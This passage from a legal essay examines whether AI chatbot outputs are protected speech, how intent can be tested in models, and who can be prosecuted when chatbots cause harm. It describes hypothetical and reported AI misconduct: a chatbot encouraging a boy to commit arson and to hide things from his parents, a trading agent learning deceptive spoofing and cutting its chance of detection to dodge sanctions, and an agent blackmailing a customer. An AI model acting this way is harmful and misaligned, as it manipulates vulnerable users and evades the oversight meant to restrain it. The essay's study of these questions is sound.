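Opponents also rely on the rights of users. *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* (Barthold, 2026) bases this argument on the right to receive information. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that barred the post office from delivering communist propaganda from abroad unless the recipient asked for it. The foreign governments that sent it had doubtful claims to constitutional protection, but the people who wanted to read it had rights of their own. By the same reasoning, someone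 who wants to read a chatbot's answer has a right to it even if nobody wrote it.

*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) replies that hearing a tree fall does not make the crash speech, because speech requires someone who intends to communicate. The comparison is weak because a chatbot's answer, unlike a falling tree, can teach its reader something about medieval history. A more important limit on the right to receive information is that it does not cover unprotected speech. AEI generally favours protection for chatbots, but its *AI Speech Is Protected but Not Immune from Liability* accepts that incitement, true threats and obscenity remain unprotected when an AI system produces them. The argument from users' rights is therefore stronger against rules that go beyond the criminal law than against the human-comparison test.

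The opponents answer that incitement requires intent, so if nobody intended the message about the garage, it was not incitement and the First Amendment protects it. The woman could then go to prison for her message while the Constitution protected the chatbot's identical one. *The Mutations of Machine Speech* (2026) calls it paradoxical that words produced without intent or accountability might receive the law's highest protection. Courts require intent partly so that people will not be afraid to speak their minds. A chatbot has no such fear, but its developer does and might respond by blocking whole subjects.

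Barthold's second argument is that AI companies exercise editorial control when they choose training data, set a model's goals and build its guardrails. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that the First Amendment protects such choices when a social network selects and arranges posts. This argument is risky for a company facing prosecution, because if the reply to the boy was the company's own expression, a prosecutor will ask why the company should not be held responsible for it. A company can consistently say that it chose a friendly persona and did not choose the message about the garage, but then its editorial right covers only the persona.

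### What courts have said about AI outputs

In *Garcia*, the suit over Sewell Setzer's suicide, the defendants argued that the First Amendment barred every claim because users had a right to receive the chatbot's speech. Judge Anne Conway accepted part of this argument in May 2025, holding that the company behind Character.AI could assert its users' rights, much as the Supreme Court had once let a beer seller challenge a law on behalf of the young men it could not sell to. She also noted that the chatbot is not a person and has no First Amendment rights.

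But the company still had to show that the output was speech, and Conway wrote that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage. The defendants had compared the app's characters to characters in video games, which the First Amendment protects. She replied that they had to explain the similarity and had failed to say "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". She relied on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody*, in which Barrett doubted whether a human makes an expressive choice when a company leaves that choice to a language model.

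Conway left open whether chatbot output is speech and, if it is, whether the claims would fail. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a critical commentary on the ruling, suggests that defence lawyers would have read the words "at this stage" as an invitation to try again later. In June 2025 CDT and EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025) supported an immediate appeal, as did FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), which warned that without protection the government would have almost limitless control over what AI systems produce. The case settled before any appeal court reviewed the ruling.

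A Georgia judge had taken a different approach the day before Conway's order. Radio host Mark Walters had sued OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT falsely described him as an embezzler. He lost, partly because he could not show actual malice, the fault that the First Amendment requires a public figure to prove. Dobson Santiago points out in *The Listener's First Amendment* that the judge applied the rules for a publisher's speech without asking whether the output was speech.

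Later rulings have not settled the question either. In April 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco let a suit against OpenAI over a murder and suicide go ahead, but decided only that the suit need not wait for a similar case in state court, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. In August a federal court in San Jose ruled against several social media companies over personalised feeds. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026), a hostile account, says the ruling protects blocking posts but not recommending them. A chatbot that fits its replies to each user arguably resembles a personalised feed, but the ruling did not concern chatbots.

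Elon Musk's company xAI sued in July 2026 over Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification", arguing that the ban infringes free speech. Judge Donovan Frank called the constitutional issues complex and declined to block the law in September while the case continued (MPR News, *Judge lets Minnesota enforce antinudification app law over xAI objection*, 2026). He said the company had waited too long and had not shown enough irreparable harm (Miller, *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI ‘nudify’ law during appeal*, 2026). A federal appeals court has since put the ban on hold (CBS News, *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban*).

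The argument has also come up in the civil suits over the Florida State University shooting. One victim's widow has told a federal court that OpenAI cannot use the First Amendment as a defense, as Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports. If courts treat chatbot output as protected speech, most negligence claims over it would probably fail unless claimants could meet the *Brandenburg* test, according to AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*.

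### The user's own choice

When an adult of sound mind makes a free and informed decision to do something dangerous or criminal, the law usually treats that person as the cause of what follows. In *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007), the defendant had prepared a syringe of heroin and handed it to a man who injected himself and died. The House of Lords quashed the defendant's manslaughter conviction because the man had chosen to take the drug. Opponents say that a user who acts on a chatbot's words has likewise made his own choice, and that neither the chatbot nor its developer caused the result.

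Tone (2026), in *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*, finds the same idea in American civil law. In *Yania v. Bigan* (1959), a coal operator taunted a visitor into jumping into a trench full of water, where he drowned. Pennsylvania's highest court held that the taunts gave the man's widow no claim, because a mentally competent adult can decide for himself whether to jump. Tone, who works for the free-speech group FIRE, thinks courts should treat much of what chatbots say like advice from a stranger.

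The rule has exceptions, and they cover many of the people in the chatbot cases. In *Kennedy* the Lords mentioned the young, the vulnerable, people who are not fully responsible for their actions, and people acting under duress or deception. The boy in the garage case is fifteen. Michelle Carter's friend was a vulnerable adult. A California court is now handling twelve suits against OpenAI together. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists five people, aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48, whose families are suing over their deaths. For the three adults, a court may have to decide how free their choice was after long conversations with ChatGPT, which their families blame.

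Civil courts can also use a looser test of causation. Ayanian explains in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* that in California a defendant's conduct need only have been a substantial factor in causing the death.

The argument that the other person chose to act is a serious obstacle to a charge of manslaughter, but it is almost no defence to incitement or complicity, because both involve such a choice. Someone who pays for a murder cannot escape punishment by pointing out that the killer was free to refuse.

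Opponents cite *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) when a company is accused of helping a wrongdoer. The family of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google for aiding and abetting terrorism, because the group had used their services to recruit and raise money. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. It held that aiding and abetting means consciously and culpably taking part in a wrongful act so as to help it succeed. The companies had offered everyone the same services, and the Court called their failure to remove the terrorists "passive nonfeasance".

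Tone argues that an AI developer accused of doing too little to limit harm is in the same position. OpenAI has made a similar argument in another of the Florida suits, saying it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

*Taamneh* helps a chatbot company less than it helps a social network. Twitter carried messages that terrorists had written, whereas a chatbot writes a new answer to what a particular user has told it. Tone accepts that coaching a person through a bank robbery differs from explaining in general how robberies work, although he doubts that a developer could foresee what individual users will do. The Supreme Court also left open the possibility of liability where a company provides its services in an unusual way or sells especially dangerous goods.

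Conway applied that distinction in *Garcia*. She let the mother pursue Google for aiding and abetting Character Technologies because Google allegedly tailored its computing services to that company and knew from its own research that the underlying technology was dangerous. A general-purpose chatbot that answers scattered questions about opening hours and ammunition is closer to Twitter. Even if a chatbot coached a robber, the prosecutor would still have to show that someone at the company consciously took part.

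### A product with a failure rate

A woman who tells a boy to burn down a garage reveals something about herself. A single reply from a chatbot reveals much less, because the chatbot generates its words partly by chance and might give sensible advice if the boy sent the same message again. Opponents of the human comparison infer that no single reply is like a person's decision. They think it is more useful to ask how often the chatbot fails, with which users, and whether a better design would fail less often.

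Suppose one companion chatbot encourages a crime in 10 of its 10 million monthly conversations, and a rival does so in 5,000 of its 10 million. The human-comparison test gives the same result for each of those replies, that a person might have committed a crime by sending it. When applied to one reply at a time, the test doesn't show that the rival is more dangerous because it encourages crimes 500 times as often.

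The law of negligence and defective products can take the difference into account. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose, Judge Learned Hand suggested that leaving out a precaution is careless if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L the size of the loss. Suppose a filter for long conversations costs $2 million a year, including the value of the good conversations it interrupts, and a serious injury costs $10 million. If the filter prevents one injury every two years, then P × L is $5 million a year and the company should install it. If it prevents one every ten years, P × L is only $1 million and leaving it out is not careless. Nobody has to ask what the chatbot meant.

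The same approach suits harm on a scale that no person could match. *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) cites an estimate that Grok generated about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days after xAI launched a new image-editing feature, including 23,000 that appeared to show children. That is about 190 images a minute. The company should not have released the feature in that form, and comparing each image with the work of a human forger would be a slow way to establish that.

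These are good reasons to measure risk, but somebody still has to define failure. Conversations have no test as obvious as whether a car stops when the driver brakes, and "a reply that would be incitement if a person sent it and meant it" is one of the clearer definitions available. An average failure rate can also mislead. A chatbot that fails once in a million conversations overall might fail far more often with depressed teenagers who have talked to it for months, and they are the users whom the criminal law on encouraging suicide does most to protect.

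Product law is also hard to apply to words. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia. A federal appeal court held that the ideas in a book are not a product and that the publisher had no duty to check them. Tone says that a reader could sue if the binding exploded, but not if the words were wrong. Ayanian adds that courts have usually treated software as a service. Someone who wants to treat a chatbot as a faulty car must therefore first rebut the comparison to a book.

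Dobson Santiago supports the distinction Conway drew in *Garcia* between defects in the app and the ideas expressed in it, but shows how slight it is. A lawnmower without a blade guard is dangerous whatever it communicates, but when a chatbot is built to hold a lonely teenager's attention with intimate, manipulative language, the defect is what it says to him.

A product can be defective and its maker can also be guilty of a crime. A carmaker that conceals a known brake fault, for example, has sold a defective car and may also have committed a crime. Similarly, if an AI company knew that its system gave 5,000 bad replies a month and did nothing, a prosecutor could use that failure rate as evidence.

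### Lawful manipulation and innocent fiction

Opponents of the human comparison object that the criminal law lets people treat one another quite badly, and that judging AI systems by it would allow nearly all of the same conduct. A man can tell a lonely friend that nobody else understands him, sulk whenever the friend wants to go to bed, and flatter him into spending money he cannot afford, all without being prosecuted. One man can do this to only a few friends, but a company can use an AI system to do it to a million users at once and test which version keeps them talking longest.

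Two of Conway's rulings in *Garcia* support them, though both concerned civil claims. She dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress partly because Florida courts usually require offensive physical contact and have found sexually explicit comments and propositions insufficient. That rule grew out of disputes between people, and a chatbot cannot touch anyone. But she allowed a consumer law claim for deceptive trade practices over characters that allegedly insisted they were real people or carried labels such as "Psychologist".

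Supporters of the comparison can answer that they propose only a minimum and that other rules can be stricter. This is a good answer as long as somebody writes those rules. Meta's old chatbot standards show how easily a company can treat the minimum as morally sufficient.

The comparison can also seem too strict. A novelist needs a villain who talks like a murderer. A researcher building a filter against grooming needs examples of what groomers write, and a mother whose son has killed himself may want to talk frankly about how he died. Any of these exchanges could look like evidence of a crime when read without the surrounding conversation. Tone describes how families sued over Dungeons & Dragons and over Netflix's *13 Reasons Why*, a drama about a teenager's suicide, and lost because their complaints were really about the content.

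Properly applied, the human-comparison test would clear all three users' conversations, because it compares the AI to a person in the same circumstances, and a person who writes a villain's speech for a novelist commits no crime. The test is hard to apply in practice because a company must judge millions of conversations automatically, and some people who say they are writing a novel are lying. A rule against "harmful" replies, or a general instruction to be ethical, would be hard to apply for the same reasons.

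### Conversations that help people in distress

Jess Miers, a law professor at the University of Akron, and Ray Yeh, a law student there, argue in *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem* that holding companies responsible for suicides could leave more people without help. They point out that more than a million people a week use general-purpose chatbots for emotional support. Nearly half of Americans with a known mental health condition never seek treatment. Some are ashamed, some fear that a crisis line will send the police, and some, such as pilots, could lose their careers. A chatbot is always available, and people may tell it things they would hide from a doctor.

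Miers and Yeh expect a company that fears liability to end conversations about suicide or to recite a crisis number at the first sign of sadness. Both responses can make things worse. For example, a person who already knows the number may feel dismissed. Miers and Yeh say that social media companies reacted to regulatory pressure by removing or hiding discussion of suicide, which drove people to places with less supervision. They also fear that companies will stop improving how well their systems detect distress. They suggest considering a liability shield like Section 230, the US law that protects online services from most claims over what their users post.

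Their evidence shows that many people value these conversations, but not that chatbots prevent more suicides than they encourage. In a study of more than 1,000 users of Replika, the app whose chatbot encouraged Jaswant Singh Chail, 30 people said it had helped them avoid suicide. These were self-reports, and a survey of current users cannot include anyone who has died. In another study, of people aged 12 to 21, 13 per cent had used chatbots for mental health advice and more than 92 per cent of those found it helpful, but advice can feel helpful and still be bad.

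Even so, their prediction about companies' behaviour is plausible. It is a strong objection to liability for every conversation that someone later links to a death, but a weaker one to the human comparison. A friend who listens to a suicidal man all night and fails to save him has normally committed no crime. She would risk prosecution only if she encouraged or helped him to kill himself. A company judged by that standard could let its chatbot listen, ask questions and talk openly about suicide. It would have less to fear if the user died than it does under the law of negligence. Its lawyers might still tell it to end the conversation, since they cannot be sure the next reply will be good.

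A shield modelled closely on Section 230 would not remove that fear completely, because Section 230 does not affect federal criminal law. It would also weaken the civil suits that give companies a financial reason to fix dangerous replies. A narrower shield, for companies that can show they tested and monitored their chatbots, would keep more of that incentive.

Civil liberties groups make a similar prediction about the GUARD Act. EFF expects it to lead companies to block young users. The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI* reports that the bill defines a chatbot as any system whose answers its developers have not fully predetermined, a definition that could cover homework helpers and customer-service tools. EFF also objects to the loss of privacy. According to The Record, users of all ages would repeatedly have to prove their age with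 identity documents, biometrics or financial data.

The bill's sponsors reply that chatbots have drawn children into sexual exchanges and encouraged some to kill themselves. That is a good argument for the two proposed crimes, but not for requiring every adult to hand over a passport or a face scan. Congress could enact the crimes without the age checks. Companies would then have less reason to collect identity documents, though a cautious company might still check ages because both crimes depend on the user being under 18.

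## Whether a model can have criminal intent, and whose intent counts instead

Free-speech lawyers say that a chatbot's message cannot be incitement if nobody intended it, and prosecutors meet the same difficulty when they look for someone to charge. The objection has four steps:

1. Most serious offences require purpose or knowledge.
2. Only something with a mind can have a purpose or know anything.
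3. A language model has no mind.
4. Nobody at the company had the required purpose or knowledge either.

If all four are true, nobody has committed the offence, even if a person who wrote the same words would go to prison. Krook (2026) assumes in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* that an AI agent "cannot have criminal intent as an artificial entity". The objection affects solicitation, the enticement of minors and most murder charges, but not offences with an objective test.

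People could deal with the question of intent by defining it so that a model can have it, judging the output by an objective standard, looking for the guilty mind among the company's staff, or no longer requiring one. Two versions of the garage case show how much these approaches differ. In the first, the freak reply, the companion company tested its chatbot thoroughly, found nothing wrong, and has never seen another message like the one about the garage. In the second, the measured pattern, the company's testers ran 10,000 conversations with simulated angry teenagers before release, and the chatbot encouraged a crime in 50 of them. The testers told the head of the product, who released the chatbot anyway.

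### Intent defined by behaviour

In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) argue that legal intent is a tool for allocating responsibility and was never simply a report of what goes on inside a mind. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a Virginia court held a man to the sale of his farm although he said he had signed as a joke, because a reasonable person would have taken him seriously. Juries in criminal trials also have to infer purpose from what the accused did. Gervais and Nay conclude that courts can apply the concept of intent to a machine's conduct without deciding whether the machine has a mind.

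This argument moves too quickly from contracts to crimes. The man in Virginia lost his farm even though he was joking, but a woman who tells the boy to burn down a garage is not guilty of solicitation if the jury believes she was joking. Her conduct is evidence of her state of mind but does not replace it. Gervais and Nay partly agree. They do not think a machine can deserve punishment, and in criminal cases they would use its behaviour mainly to judge the people who deployed it.

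Asking what a model intended requires a definition that investigators can test. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) offer one in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. An agent intended an outcome if a different action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action been guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. In their example, Bob burns down his own garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. He would not have lit the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, so he intended to get the money. He would still have lit it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he did not intend to destroy the car.

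In simplified form, the agent intended the outcomes Y if

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π′, with Y fixed as π would have made it]

where π is what the agent does, π′ is an alternative, U measures how well things turn out for the agent, and E is the average over chance. Y must also be the smallest set of outcomes for which this holds. Someone who gives to charity to help people, impress friends and save tax intends all three results, but not the newsletter that comes with them.

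Nobody can observe a chatbot's U directly, so Ward and colleagues add a version that needs only behaviour. It tests whether the system acts differently when the outcome is already guaranteed. They prove that the two versions agree for an agent that always chooses the best action and changes course only when it gains by doing so. They then tried the behavioural version on GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about taking aspirin, the model told him to call for help and not to treat himself. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, the model answered the question about aspirin, so by this definition it had intended him to get help.

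### A chatbot that asks for secrecy

Suppose the companion chatbot urges the boy not to tell his parents about their conversations. Investigators could change one fact at a time and rerun each version of the conversation a hundred times from just before that message. The UK AI Security Institute used a similar method to replay an incident in which a model had attacked a real software project.

| What the boy now says | What it suggests if the chatbot stops urging secrecy |
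|---|---|
| He never tells his parents anything | The chatbot intended to keep his parents from finding out |
| He will go on talking to it whatever his parents think | Secrecy was a means of keeping him talking |
| His parents are called Anna and Paul | Nothing about intent, since the replies change with any small change in wording |

If the chatbot urged secrecy in 60 of the original hundred reruns, in 58 after being told the parents' names, and in 9 after the boy promised to go on talking, that would be good evidence that its aim was to keep him talking.

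That aim is not a crime. Groomers often ask for secrecy, but a prosecutor would still have to connect the request to a sexual purpose or some other element of an offence. With that connection, the secrecy would also count as intended, because courts treat the means to an intended end as intended. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) cites an English case from 1960 in which a man bribed a mayor to expose corruption. The court held that he had still intended to corrupt the mayor.

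The test has a serious weakness when the agent is a language model. The chatbot learned from human writing, in which people rarely ask a friend to keep a secret that the friend has already promised to keep. It may stop asking only because the request no longer fits the conversation. A system that only imitates people with intentions would therefore pass the test, just as a system with its own intentions would.

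Changing a fact can also change more than investigators intend. GPT-4 translated instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user named the explosive and said he already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that the model had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest instead that the model may not have recognised the instructions until he named the explosive, or that the name may have led it to put caution ahead of helpfulness.

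A model's written reasoning can help show what it intended. Ward and colleagues told GPT-4 to make a user say "banana", told it that the user would say "monkey" first, and asked it to write out its reasoning. GPT-4 wrote that it needed to get the user to say "monkey". A similar note about the boy's parents would be strong evidence of intent. But a model's written reasoning may omit or misdescribe what produced the reply, and some replies come with no reasoning.

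Interpretability, the study of a model's internal activity, can supply further clues. By late 2026 researchers could identify some of the concepts active while a model writes and translate some of that activity into text, but they could not give a court a complete and reliable account of why a model produced particular words. Ashton was more hopeful in 2021. An English judge had once told a jury that they could not take the top off a man's head to see his intent, and Ashton replied that algorithms "can be peered into". This is true of a program that calculates and stores the probability of each result, but a language model has no labelled forecast of what the boy will do.

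Gervais and Nay tested for persistence, another kind of evidence. They asked a coding agent to build a working server and sabotaged its attempts with missing files, blocked permissions and other faults. In 50 trials it often changed its methods but never switched to a different goal. Courts infer purpose from this sort of behaviour in people. But another AI tool designed and ran the experiment and first assessed the results, with little human steering. The goal also came from the instructions, so the experiment provides little evidence about a chatbot that nobody told to cause a fire. It would be more useful to see how the chatbot responds when the boy says he would rather talk to his mother. If it tries one argument after another, a jury would find it harder to dismiss the first message as an accident.

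### Side effects, and the two cases

The definition of intent that Ward and colleagues use leaves out side effects, but the law sometimes treats them as intended. A man who blows up an airliner for the insurance money may not want the passengers to die, yet he knows they will if the bomb goes off. Ashton includes such results, and expects algorithms to cause criminal harm more often as a side effect than as an aim.

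Ashton also says that an agent aims at a result if it foresees that its action could cause the result and could instead do something less likely to cause it. This is too broad, because it would mean that the woman who eggs the boy on for fun intended the fire, when she was only reckless.

A behavioural test cannot show that the chatbot intended anything by such a rare reply. If the reply turns up once in a million reruns, investigators will almost certainly see no encouragement either before or after they change the facts.

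The measured pattern provides enough behaviour to test, but the result may not help a prosecutor. Investigators could have the boy say that a friend is going to burn the garage that night whatever he does. If the chatbot still urges him to do it himself, it was not encouraging him in order to get the garage burned. This result is quite likely for a chatbot trained to be agreeable, because it would agree with an angry boy whether or not the garage burned. Even a well-documented pattern of encouragement may therefore not show that the chatbot's purpose was for anyone to commit a crime.

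### What a reasonable person would have meant or done

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, accept that current AI systems lack human-like intentions and think the law can manage without them. Courts can ascribe intention to a program by presuming that it intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. They can also ask whether the people who designed, maintained and deployed the program acted reasonably, even where the law would require a human defendant to have been reckless or worse. Ayres and Balkin argue that a company should not be able to lower its duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI.

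As Ayres and Balkin point out, the fear of self-censorship behind *Counterman* does not apply to a program, but it still applies to the developer. Some extra caution by developers may be acceptable in civil law, and the two applications Ayres and Balkin work through, defamation and copyright, mostly concern civil liability. Under their standard, a criminal court would convict people of offences that require purpose on proof only that they were careless.

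English judges once did something similar in *DPP v Smith* (1961), when the House of Lords held that a person could be taken to intend the natural consequences of his act if a reasonable person would have foreseen them. As Ashton recounts, the rule did not last, because it blurred the line between murder and manslaughter.

The two methods also lead to different results for the freak reply. A reasonable person who had read the boy's messages for weeks would have expected a fire, so under the presumption the reply counts as intentional encouragement, however unlikely the chatbot was to produce it. But the company tested thoroughly and acted reasonably, so it is not liable. These results are consistent only if ascribed intention is used to classify the message and reasonableness is used to decide whether anyone is liable for it. A regulator could work this way, and on one reading of section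 192(7) of the Online Safety Act, Ofcom already should. In the measured pattern, the message is classified the same way, but the company is liable unless it can justify the release.

### What the staff knew, and when

In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a contract case, a court in Singapore decided whose knowledge counts when a program acts alone. A fault at a cryptocurrency exchange led a trading program to make deals at about 250 times the going rate. The program's programmer had set that price nine months earlier, for use when the market supplied no data. The exchange argued that the deals were void because the company using the program knew the buyers were mistaken. Because the program was deterministic, always giving the same output for the same input, the court looked at what the programmer had known when writing it. The exchange lost on that point because it could not prove that the programmer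 knew anyone accepting the price would be making a mistake.

Nobody wrote the message about the garage, so the programmer's state of mind is much less useful here. Gervais and Nay instead look for recklessness in the decision to deploy. Internal test results could help prove each element of recklessness against the head of the product. Under the Model Penal Code, one element is that taking the risk was a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would have behaved.

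| What the prosecutor must show | Useful evidence | The defence's likely reply |
|---|---|---|
| She knew of the risk | The test report, with proof that she read it before release | The testers only pretended to be teenagers |
| The risk was substantial | 50 failures in 10,000 conversations, and the harm that could follow | Few users act on such a message |
| The risk was unjustifiable | An available fix, its cost, and her reason for rejecting it | The fix would have blocked many helpful conversations |
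| Releasing it was a gross departure | Rivals' practice, and her own company's rules | Others released chatbots with similar results |

The same report may prove knowledge as well as recklessness. Ashton points out that a tiny chance of a bad outcome can become a large one when an automated system repeats an action often enough. If real conversations go wrong as often as the tests did, 0.5 per cent of the time, the chance of at least one encouraging reply in the first 1,000 conversations with angry teenagers is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99 per cent. Under the Code, someone who is practically certain of a result knows of it.

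A manager can know that the chatbot will encourage someone without knowing that there will be a fire. Suppose one in a hundred boys who receive such a message acts on it. A thousand conversations then produce about five messages and a 5 per cent chance of a fire. After 100,000 conversations, the chance of at least one fire is above 99 per cent. Even if their chatbots were equally dangerous, the manager of a small service would be reckless about the fire, while the manager of a large one would know that it was coming. A court might reasonably refuse to let the size of the business decide the level of fault. It would then have to explain why practical certainty counts as knowledge for a man with a bomb but not for the manager of the large service.

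When she received the report matters, because she may learn of the risk while the chatbot is already online. If the report reached her a week after release, she was not reckless on the day of release but may have become reckless by leaving the chatbot running. If the testers instead worked for the developer of the underlying model, and the developer never passed on their report, the companion company may have been no worse than negligent. In that case the developer knew of the risk, but may not have known that another company would use the model to play a devoted friend to fifteen-year-olds.

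There is no report for the freak reply, so the prosecutor would have to rely on the general knowledge that chatbots sometimes misbehave. Gervais and Nay think that growing evidence about AI behaviour makes it harder for companies to deny awareness, and that a company may count as wilfully blind if it declines to run available stress tests in a high-risk setting. That argument does not work against a company that looked carefully and found nothing. Nerantzi and Sartor (2024) add in *‘Hard AI Crime’* that convicting people because some harm was possible in the abstract resembles liability without fault.

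Recklessness is not enough for solicitation, even in the case of the measured pattern. Gervais and Nay suggest offences of endangerment, which punish someone for creating an unjustified risk whether or not harm follows. The Model Penal Code already has a general offence of recklessly putting others in danger of death or serious injury, and legislators could write a version for deploying AI systems. Like the offences in the GUARD Act, it would require a mental element in the decision to release the system. The head of the product could therefore be guilty before any boy lit a match. The company behind the freak reply would not be guilty, even if harm followed. Gervais and Nay still want criminal law to be a backstop to civil and regulatory penalties, and warn that broad endangerment offences could discourage useful work.

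### Convicting without a guilty mind

Legislators could avoid all these difficulties by dropping the mental element. Krook proposes strict liability for some crimes by AI agents, including offences for developers whose systems cause public harm. Krook's main concern is an agent that hires people online to do physical jobs. Each job may look innocent to the person who does it, and the user may have asked only for something lawful. Krook would hold users and hired workers strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge. A courier who unsuspectingly delivered a parcel for an agent could then be guilty if a court decided that everyone knows such errands are risky.

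The US Supreme Court refused to drop the mental element for theft of government property in *Morissette v. United States* (1952). Joseph Morissette had taken spent bomb casings from an Air Force range, believing that the government had abandoned them. Without that element, he would have been guilty of theft for an honest mistake.

Under what Nerantzi and Sartor call the culpability principle, a court should convict someone of a stigmatic offence only if that person is morally to blame. A court that convicts an innocent person tells the public something false and damaging about them. Strict liability would make the company guilty in both versions of the garage case. A judge could fine it less for the freak reply, but no one could tell from the conviction whether the company had ignored a warning or done everything it reasonably could.

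The hardest cases for the culpability principle are those in which an AI system seems to act with a purpose and no human is to blame. Nerantzi and Sartor call these hard AI crimes, a term Ashton takes from *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, by Abbott and Sarch. In Nerantzi and Sartor's main example, a company tells a trading agent to maximise profit. With no human involved in its decisions, the agent learns to mislead other traders about demand by placing large orders that it will cancel. When a person does this on purpose, it is a crime called spoofing. Nobody at the company intends it or could reasonably have foreseen it, but the agent uses deception as a means to profit. The case of Navinder Sarao, the British trader whose spoofing contributed to a brief crash in US share prices in 2010, was different. His software carried out his own plan, so the authorities could trace the intent to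 him.

Neither version of the garage case is a hard AI crime. In the version with the freak reply, nothing shows that the chatbot was pursuing a goal, so Nerantzi and Sartor would probably call it an accident. In the version with the measured pattern, a human foresaw the harm. In a later chapter, Nerantzi and Sartor (2025, in *Crimes without criminals*) divide harms caused by AI into easy, medium and hard cases and find a culpability gap only in the hard ones. The gap is therefore narrower than the original objection suggests, though it could grow as companies give agents broader goals and more freedom.

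Nerantzi and Sartor would leave the gap in criminal law open and deter the agent through a separate system of sanctions. They imagine an agent that chooses whatever has the highest expected value. Market manipulation earns it 10 units, or 8 if someone detects it, and the chance of detection is 20 per cent. Honest trading earns 2. Without a sanction, manipulation has an expected value of 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 10 = 9.6, so the agent manipulates the market. With a sanction of 100 on detection, the expected value falls to 0.2 × (8 − 100) + 0.8 × 10 = −10.4, so the agent trades honestly. Any sanction above 38 would be enough. Unlike a human being, the agent has no moral right against being used as a means of deterrence, and it weighs expected gains and losses the way economists assume criminals do.

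This works only while the agent expects to be caught. If it finds a way to cut the chance of detection to 5 per cent, manipulation is worth 4.9 even with the sanction of 100, so the agent manipulates again. An agent like this is much like the "AI henchman" that supporters of law-following AI want to avoid. A companion chatbot also doesn't calculate expected penalties before it answers a boy, so its developer would have to build the sanction in through training.

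That gives a court a human decision to examine. A research project at the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law proposes punishing only people who fail to build a mechanism for legal compliance into their AI agents, or who delegate to them carelessly. If "carelessly" means ordinary negligence, a prosecutor would have less to prove than with recklessness, but would still have to prove fault.

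### Evidence that would settle the dispute

Investigators could settle part of the dispute by experiment if companies kept the exact version of the model, its instructions and the full conversation. They should first rerun the conversation, because a reply that looked like a one-off may appear in three reruns out of ten once the boy has complained about the neighbour for weeks. That would be a pattern the company's tests missed. Investigators should then test any explanation of the reply, whether it comes from written reasoning or from interpretability, by using it to predict what the model will do when they change the facts. If such explanations kept predicting correctly, it would be hard to maintain that the model had no goal in the sense Ward and colleagues define.

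They would not convince someone who thinks that intent requires a conscious mind, because no rerun can show whether the model has one. That disagreement matters much more if the defendant is the model than if it is the head of the product. At her trial, the court would have to decide whether a manager who knows the failure rate, but has never heard of the boy, has the awareness that the offence requires. An appeal court could answer that in a case where the prosecution had the test report, proof of when she read it, and her reasons for going ahead.

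## Whether an AI system could itself be a defendant

A few lawyers would put the AI system itself on trial for hard AI crimes, for which no human is to blame. The system would first need legal personality, so that a court could try it in its own name.

### Persons that are not people

In 1892 the bootmaker Aron Salomon turned his London business into a company and kept nearly all the shares. When the company failed, its liquidator tried to make him pay its debts. In *Salomon v Salomon* (1897) the House of Lords held that he did not owe them because the company was a separate person. Parliament had let people create a legal person by registering documents, and nobody supposed that the company had a mind.

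*AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper by the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, calls legal personality a creation of legal systems. Temples in India and a river in New Zealand have it, while a dog, which is presumably conscious, does not. A legislature could therefore make a chatbot a legal person without first deciding whether it has experiences.

A legislature that made an AI system a legal person could choose which rights and duties to attach. An American company can own property, sign contracts and commit crimes, but it cannot vote or marry. In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the law professors Ryan Abbott and Alex Sarch suggest that an AI system's legal personality could consist entirely of obligations.

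The comparison with companies has an important weakness. A court that convicts a company has usually found a guilty employee first, but there is no such employee in the cases that make lawyers think of prosecuting an AI system.

### Hallevy's three models

Suppose the companion company uses an AI agent to win back customers who have cancelled. The agent tells one man that it will send his private conversations to his wife unless he renews. A person who did this would be guilty of blackmail.

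The Israeli criminal law professor Gabriel Hallevy (2010), in *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities*, proposed three models of liability for such cases.

1. **Perpetration via another.** A manager told the agent to blackmail the man. The law treats the agent like a five-year-old whom an adult sends to deliver drugs. The child is innocent, and the adult is guilty of the crime.
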